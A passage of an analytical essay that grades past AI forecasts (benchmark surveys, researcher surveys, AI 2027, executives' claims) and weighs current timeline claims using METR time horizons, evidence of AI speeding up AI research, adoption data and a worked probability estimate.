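| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
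| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts beat the no-change baseline on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast missed by 7 points and the baseline by 9. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of that benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 difficult problems rejected correct solutions. The problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a score of 88% would have been hard to reach honestly.

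Respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Some had not extrapolated its trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking abilities. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was too low. OpenAI's share of that figure dated from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. Forecasters also did not expect revenue to grow nearly fivefold in a year.

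Respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. They put the probability of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each. Three decisions by one company are too small a sample to support strong conclusions.

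One respondent wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her December 2024 forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had made the opposite errors before, as far as she could tell without a written record.

### Forecasts that came due in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, company leaders and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%, the forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

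But the test had only 15 hard problems, so 14% meant solving two and 33% meant solving five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. AI systems as a group therefore improved less suddenly than the best single score suggests.

The State of AI Report, produced annually by an investment firm, makes forecasts for the following year and later grades them itself. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%. The grading looks fairly lenient. For 2026, it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. It counted this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in one web development ranking, though it noted that this was not an overall lead. The forecasts had no probabilities,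 so nobody can tell whether 48% is better or worse than the forecasters expected.

Other forecasts for 2026 have not yet resolved. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes AI Digest's repeat of its survey with new questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast the length of the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, which METR measures by how long the task takes a skilled human. The panel expected it to grow from 1.5 hours in April to between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year.

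### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They answered questions about 32 milestones and expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. The table gives the year by which they saw an even chance of success on four of the milestones and on truck driving, which the survey covered in separate questions about occupations.

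| Milestone | Even-odds year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed: robots were still much slower |
| Translating as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Probably met for widely spoken languages |
| Writing a good high-school essay | 2026 | About three years early, with GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Not yet due; driverless freight remains limited |
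| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | About 25 years early |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, where the best student scored 90. The researchers' forecasts were roughly right about translation and too optimistic about laundry, but they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

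They may have repeated the mistake in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, who expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. OpenAI warned that the unchecked results could contain errors. If top journals accept even a few of the papers, the forecast was about 19 years too late.

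Milestones like these are hard to grade because the 2023 survey called a task feasible if a leading laboratory "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but a task without one may be feasible too, since perhaps no laboratory has tried it. It is therefore easier to show that a forecast was too late than too early.

Researchers in the surveys also estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Their dates for 32 individual tasks changed much less between 2022 and 2023. On average those dates moved one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

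*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a different survey from late 2019, also gave 2060. Among respondents who had taken part in 2016, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

### How wording moves the date

Half of the respondents in the 2023 survey gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a wait of 34 years. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift since 2022, but the shift still seems real because even 34 years is less than the combined 37 years of the previous survey.

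Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. Respondents gave 2116 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation, 69 years later than the year they gave for every task. This gap makes little sense, because a machine that could do every task better than people should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that respondents were thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

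Forecasts also vary with the respondent's background. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. In 2023, respondents from Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than everyone else. The median date from such a survey therefore depends on who answers and how the question is asked, as well as on what researchers know.

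Wording can also mislead the people who report results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally presented 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panel members had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to events. The institute changed the wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

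### AI 2027 and other scenarios

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. This scenario describes, period by period, how AI might automate its own research and become superhuman within about three years. It includes enough numerical predictions to be graded, and the group has graded it twice.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted.

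The 65% figure is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power. The writers also judged most of their descriptive predictions correct, including that personal AI assistants would struggle to find many users. Some of these predictions were easy, and the writers concede that one passage, on how companies train models, was already true when published.

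By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise from its first estimate may come from a change of method, because the second grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had scored badly. The largest error was now the predicted rise in public concern about AI, which did not appear in the survey the group used. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group had seen no sign of this.

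Critics think the average hides the most important number, how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that progress on this measure was only 17% of what the scenario implied. Kokotajlo replied that the group had since lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025, so its starting point had been too high but the speed-up had grown at roughly the expected rate. Neither side can settle this by measurement. In a randomised trial by METR, developers took longer over their tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, while Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times as fast.

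A more basic objection, from a reader of the same blog, is that the scenario describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an abrupt acceleration, so a good match in 2025 and 2026 hardly tests the predicted acceleration.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo concedes that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would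 fade in importance.

### Executives and sceptics

Company heads and well-known sceptics also make dated claims, usually in interviews and posts.

| Speaker | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | False |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | Companies will probably have AI that can be "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Debatable: coding agents did some engineering work but needed supervision |
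| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Not shown, except perhaps in software |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | False for the industry |
| Yann LeCun, Meta, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text is "never gonna learn" that an object on a table moves with the table | None | False if a correct answer counts |
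| Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will earn A grades on five of six of his economics exams | January 2029 | Looks likely to fail: GPT-4 earned an A on one exam that March |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | AI agents will be "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses | End of 2025 | Mostly true, though coding was a large exception |

Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. But in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put Claude's share of the code it merged in May 2026 at over 80%. The two statements may count code differently, but by the later figure, even Anthropic had not clearly reached 90% eight months after the deadline. Still, Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was right to expect a very large change.

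LeCun's claim failed quickly, since language models could correctly answer questions like his by 2023. His defenders can reply that describing what happens to the object is different from understanding it, but that reply makes the claim much harder to test. Caplan usually bets against other people's extreme positions, but this time he took a risky one himself. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of his exams, and he assumed that further progress would be slow.

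Whenever the executives were wrong, they had expected too much too soon, while LeCun and Caplan underestimated what language models would learn. Marcus did better with a prediction about reliability. *AI 2027* predicted nearly the same thing, that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, so the success of this prediction isn't evidence for either side's view of the longer future.

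Like the older case histories, these famous claims can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Many others have no date. Altman, for example, said that ten-person, billion-dollar companies would appear "pretty soon".

### Which kinds of claim went wrong

A common summary is that people underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its practical effects. The first half fits the Metaculus tournament, the 2022 tournament and the expert panel's programming question. But the median benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were mostly close, and *AI 2027* predicted coding benchmark scores that were too high.

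The evidence for the first half is also weaker than it looks, because large language models produced all four AI outcomes, and one better model tends to raise several scores at once. If the outcomes were independent and the forecasters of 2022 perfectly calibrated, probabilities as low as the superforecasters' average of 9.7% would come up about once in 1,000 tries, and ones as low as the experts' average of 24.6% about once in 25. If the four results had a single cause, they would count as one question, and the chances would be roughly one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The true chances lie somewhere in between.

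In the AI Digest survey, four of the five benchmark scores came in above the median forecast, two of them by very little. Even if the five results were independent, this would not show that the forecasters were biased, because at least four of five scores would exceed an unbiased forecaster's medians about 19% of the time.

Most of the 2022 forecasters were not AI specialists and had not yet seen ChatGPT, while the AI Digest respondents followed AI closely and had watched two years of rapid progress. Knowledge, enthusiasm and recent experience may all have improved the respondents' benchmark forecasts, but we can't tell which did. A forecaster who responded to the errors of 2022 by always guessing higher would have done worse on SWE-bench Verified.

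The second half of the summary holds for some effects but not for revenue. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. But the survey respondents, who were unusually optimistic about AI, predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies were earning a year later. Revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain, so it is closer to a measure of adoption than of AI's effects. The revenue results from the survey and the grading of *AI 2027* are also closer to one observation than two, because both include OpenAI's fast growth.

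Progress may also be slower on physical tasks, since the laundry forecast for robots did not come true on time and driverless trucks remain rare, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament falls due in 2030 and will provide a larger test. Those forecasts look about eight years ahead, and several cover employment and the size of the software industry, where AI forecasts have been tested least so far.

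## Applying the record to current AI timeline claims

Current forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to about 2050. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they use similar names for different things.

### The main unresolved claims

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has changed his forecast date twice in about a year. In late 2025 he said that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave a new date of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. 一色 (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's December 2025 model put AI that writes software almost unaided in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. In November 2026 Kokotajlo returned to 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*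 (2026) quotes him as saying that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, seems to be coming that year after all.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this researcher as a model that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI do what people intend). OpenAI gives no probability of meeting this target.

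In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a test of common sense, and succeed at an old video game. To count as the first general AI system, it must, among other things, pass a harder conversation test and assemble a model car.

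The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a stricter definition in its April and May 2026 survey, which required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it comes by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

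In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That period would begin once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be only one or two years away, though it could also take much longer.

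The best-known opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades.

| Source | Claim | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | Capability |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | Capability |
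| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Capability |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Capability |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than top professionals at all non-physical work | 2047 to 2050, if before 2100 | Capability |
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten | About 2032 to 2038, if powerful AI comes in 2027 or 2028 | Effect |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic effects take decades | None | Adoption and effect |

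Nobody can show that Amodei's claim is wrong until somebody agrees that powerful AI has arrived, and "decades" has no end date either. Some of the most alarming recent statements are even harder to score. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months. If no such disaster happens by May 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong.

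### Projecting the METR time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely used trend for testing the capability claims. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks mostly involve software and research engineering.

Nobody disputes that the horizon has grown exponentially, but the doubling time depends on where the series starts. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gave these figures:

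| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days (confidence interval 107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days |

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same.

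The newest figures come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). These numbers are second-hand, so the projection below is only as reliable as they are.

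We can first check which of METR's older rates would have predicted them. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and Astra followed 283 days later:

horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(283 / doubling time)

A doubling time of 196.5 days gives about 14 hours, and one of 88.6 days gives about 49 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the faster rate was much closer, although METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

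Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a model needs 2.1 more doublings to reach a working month (167 hours) and 5.6 to reach a working year (2,000 hours). A higher required success rate puts the dates back. When METR tested GPT-5, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. That is a factor of 5.5, or about 2.5 doublings. If the factor stays the same, the dates are:

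| Task length | Success rate | Doubling every 88.6 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 50% | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| One working month | 80% | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| One working year | 50% | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year | 80% | August 2028 | January 2031 |

If an automated researcher must handle year-long projects, only one of these four dates comes before OpenAI's target of March 2028, and that date allows the system to fail half the time. OpenAI could reasonably say that handling month-long projects is enough, since a researcher can divide a long project into shorter ones. In that case, three of the four dates meet the target.

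Measurement errors shift all of these dates. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR assumes, every date comes one doubling time later, which is three months at the fast rate and six and a half at the slow one. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist in the same field might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would add 10 months at the fast rate and 21 at the slow one.

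None of this allows for a change in the trend itself, and extrapolation errors grow quickly with a record this short. Some recent projections have been too fast and others too slow. *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. A reader of tdko's post correctly doubted that any model would come close by then, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected three to four hours by the end of 2026, so its forecast was too slow.

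*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a larger miss. Its researchers measure the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. They had projected from data up to April 2026 that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was released that September, and its horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scores near the top of their test.

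### Real research work is harder than the tests

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The research tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI agents are messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on those lasting two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on those lasting four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore roughly two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests.

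Naam compares real and test-based horizons at 80% success. He puts the real horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or 15 to 33 months in the table above. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from the tests.

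OpenAI's other figures look less discouraging. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is close to METR's slow rate or faster. If the odds of success kept improving as they did between March and October, agents would complete about 92% of both groups of tasks by March 2028. That projection rests on only two data points, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the figures understate the progress.

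An AI that completed a day's work 92% of the time would still not be a researcher. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models, and staff told the company that people still choose better research directions. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish,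 so judgement, the capability that matters most for OpenAI's target, is the hardest to extrapolate.

### Whether AI that speeds up AI research breaks the pattern

Historical base rates come from technologies that people developed. Those who expect an intelligence explosion argue that these rates are therefore a poor guide to AI timelines, because better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI sooner.

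How much this matters depends on whether each advance speeds up or slows down the next. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, so a step that used to take a year takes six months. If each step speeds research up by another half, the next takes four months and the one after that less than three. Even an endless series of such steps would take only 18 months in total, so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the process. If the speed stays at double, ten steps take five years. If each step instead makes research a tenth slower, because the remaining problems are harder, ten steps take 8.4 years, which is not much faster than at the old speed.

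The strongest evidence for a large effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it was not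 confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi infers that AI able to improve itself without people may be less than a year away. He points out that the acceleration is clear only in Anthropic's unreleased models, so people who look at public models will notice it late. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these measurements closely, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year, and the actual speed-up was larger.

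There are good reasons to expect less. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Naam attributes much of the rise to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in public data and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models for the tasks.

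OpenAI's data also point to a smaller effect. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. Yet OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of the Epoch index, only 17% more than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. Some of the benefit may appear later, in models still in training, but progress has clearly not sped up by anything close to the elevenfold increase in AI labour. This also suggests that the informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff said they worked about 12 times as fast, are a poor measure of research speed. METR called the polls very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's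 use of a staff survey, objecting to its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

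The public evidence supports a speed-up in research, probably of 1.2 to 2 times, on tasks that are easy to check. One year of data can't show whether the next advances will add to it. Even a doubling would be unusual among the technologies in the historical record. It would halve the wait for a capability but leave the time firms need to adopt it largely unchanged. If a capability were six years away and wide use took another fifteen, doubling the speed of research would shorten the total from 21 years to 18.

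### "AI as normal technology" and the economic data

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on that second period. They separate four stages: inventing new methods, developing products, starting to use them, and reorganising work around them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also distinguish having tried AI from relying on it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but by one estimate it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

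Current surveys of firms fit this pattern. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that share keeps growing linearly, it will reach half of all firms in 2031. If it grows exponentially at a steady rate, it will reach half in 2029. Either date would be fast by historical standards, but the survey counts a firm that uses AI a little the same as one that has reorganised around it. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

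Revenue is growing much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in the first part of 2026. Press reports in August put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $100 billion. If that revenue kept growing 8 times a year, it would exceed the output of the world economy around the end of 2029, so growth must slow sharply within about three years. The growth so far is still the best evidence against the expectation of slow adoption, because companies and individuals are paying to use AI.

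Evidence of larger effects is weaker. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Something other than writing code, perhaps testing or demand, now limits output. In a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower relative to their peers. The gap may show the first effects of AI on hiring, though it's hard to separate AI from other changes that affect young people in those jobs.

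The data so far favour Narayanan and Kapoor on AI's effects, less so on the speed of adoption, and their predictions about capability are doing worse. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. In the Metaculus tournament of early 2026, bots nearly matched a team of professional forecasters, so the first prediction has narrowly held so far. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money to charity isn't clearly against a person's interest, so the second prediction hasn't strictly failed, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

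### Amodei's claim about biology

To deliver 50 years of medical progress in ten, AI would have to make research, testing and approval five times as fast overall. If it doubled the share of drugs that pass the second phase of trials, where most fail, twice as many drugs would reach patients, but each would still need about ten years of trials. Nearly all the drugs approved in the first ten years after powerful AI arrived would therefore be ones that were already being tested when it arrived.

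Amodei anticipates this objection, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect a benefit. A drug with a large effect can move much faster. The lung cancer drug crizotinib took four years from the discovery of its target to approval, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took less than one. This reasoning applies best to diseases with a single known cause and results that appear within months. The argument is weakest for his suggestion that the human lifespan might double to 150 years, since a trial would have to follow people for decades or rely on an early sign of slower ageing. The claim's wording covers both cases, so a grader in the 2030s could find enough evidence to call it either true or false.

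### Incentives and moving definitions

Many of the people making these claims benefit if others believe them. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* calls such scenarios practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to think AGI is close. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR published its findings in the same month that Anthropic planned to go public.

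Anthropic also had a reason to report slower progress, because its safety policy treats a doubling of its research pace as a warning threshold. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models. Sceptics such as Marcus also have public reputations that a sudden breakthrough would damage. These incentives are a reason to ask for better evidence from each speaker, but they don't show in which direction a forecast is wrong.

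Forecasters can also change their minds for good reasons. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to around 2030, Marcus declared that AGI was not coming in 2027, and within about a year Kokotajlo was back at 2027. Good forecasters update often, but usually in small steps. A swing of three years in each direction suggests that his date depends heavily on the latest few measurements, and that a wide range would describe his knowledge better than a single year.

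Changing the definition of AGI shifts the forecast date as much as new evidence does. Metaculus forecasters give dates more than four years apart for two kinds of "general AI". The panel used a stricter definition and gave dates at least 14 years later still, though different people answered. A company could announce AGI under a loose definition while a sceptic denied it under a strict one, and both could claim that their forecast had come true. A forecast can be scored only if it keeps its original definition.

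### A worked estimate

The following example applies the combined methods to the effect claim that by the end of 2036 AI will have doubled the growth of US output per hour, from about 2% a year to 4%, for at least two years. Every input is illustrative.

Take the route in which AI first meets Davidson's definition of AGI, matching people at virtually any cognitive task at no greater cost. To leave time for adoption, this has to happen by the end of 2032. The reference class is technologies that a serious research field is trying to build. Using his cautious starting value of 300, and counting research effort instead of years, six years of work at the present pace gives:

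15 / (300 + 175 + 15 − 1) = 3.1%

The time horizon has grown quickly and AI seems to be speeding up research, but models remain weak at judgement and on messy work. Suppose this mix of trend evidence is ten times as likely if such AI is coming by 2032 as if it is not. The odds then rise from 0.032 to 0.32, a probability of 24%.

Suppose further that, if the capability arrives, there is a 40% chance that half of US firms will use it for core work by the end of 2034. Few technologies have spread so fast, but firms could add this one to computers they already own. If they do, suppose that there is a 50% chance that productivity growth doubles by the deadline. Information technology roughly doubled it from 1995 to 2004, but only after decades of use. The chance that all three happen is:

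0.24 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.048, or about 5%

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the capability (3.1%) | 1.3% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Strength of the trend evidence (10) | 3 | 1.7% | 30 | 9.7% |
| Adoption given capability (40%) | 20% | 2.4% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Effect given adoption (50%) | 25% | 2.4% | 80% | 7.7% |

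The result ranges from 0.2% with every input at its low value to 35% with every input at its high value, so people who disagree moderately about each step can reach very different results. The result is most sensitive to the strength of the trend evidence, which is also the input with the least data.

Someone who believes that AI has doubled the speed of research could count twice as much effort over the six years, which would raise the base rate to 6.0% and the final answer to about 8%. But they can't also include the speed-up in the trend evidence, because that would count it twice.

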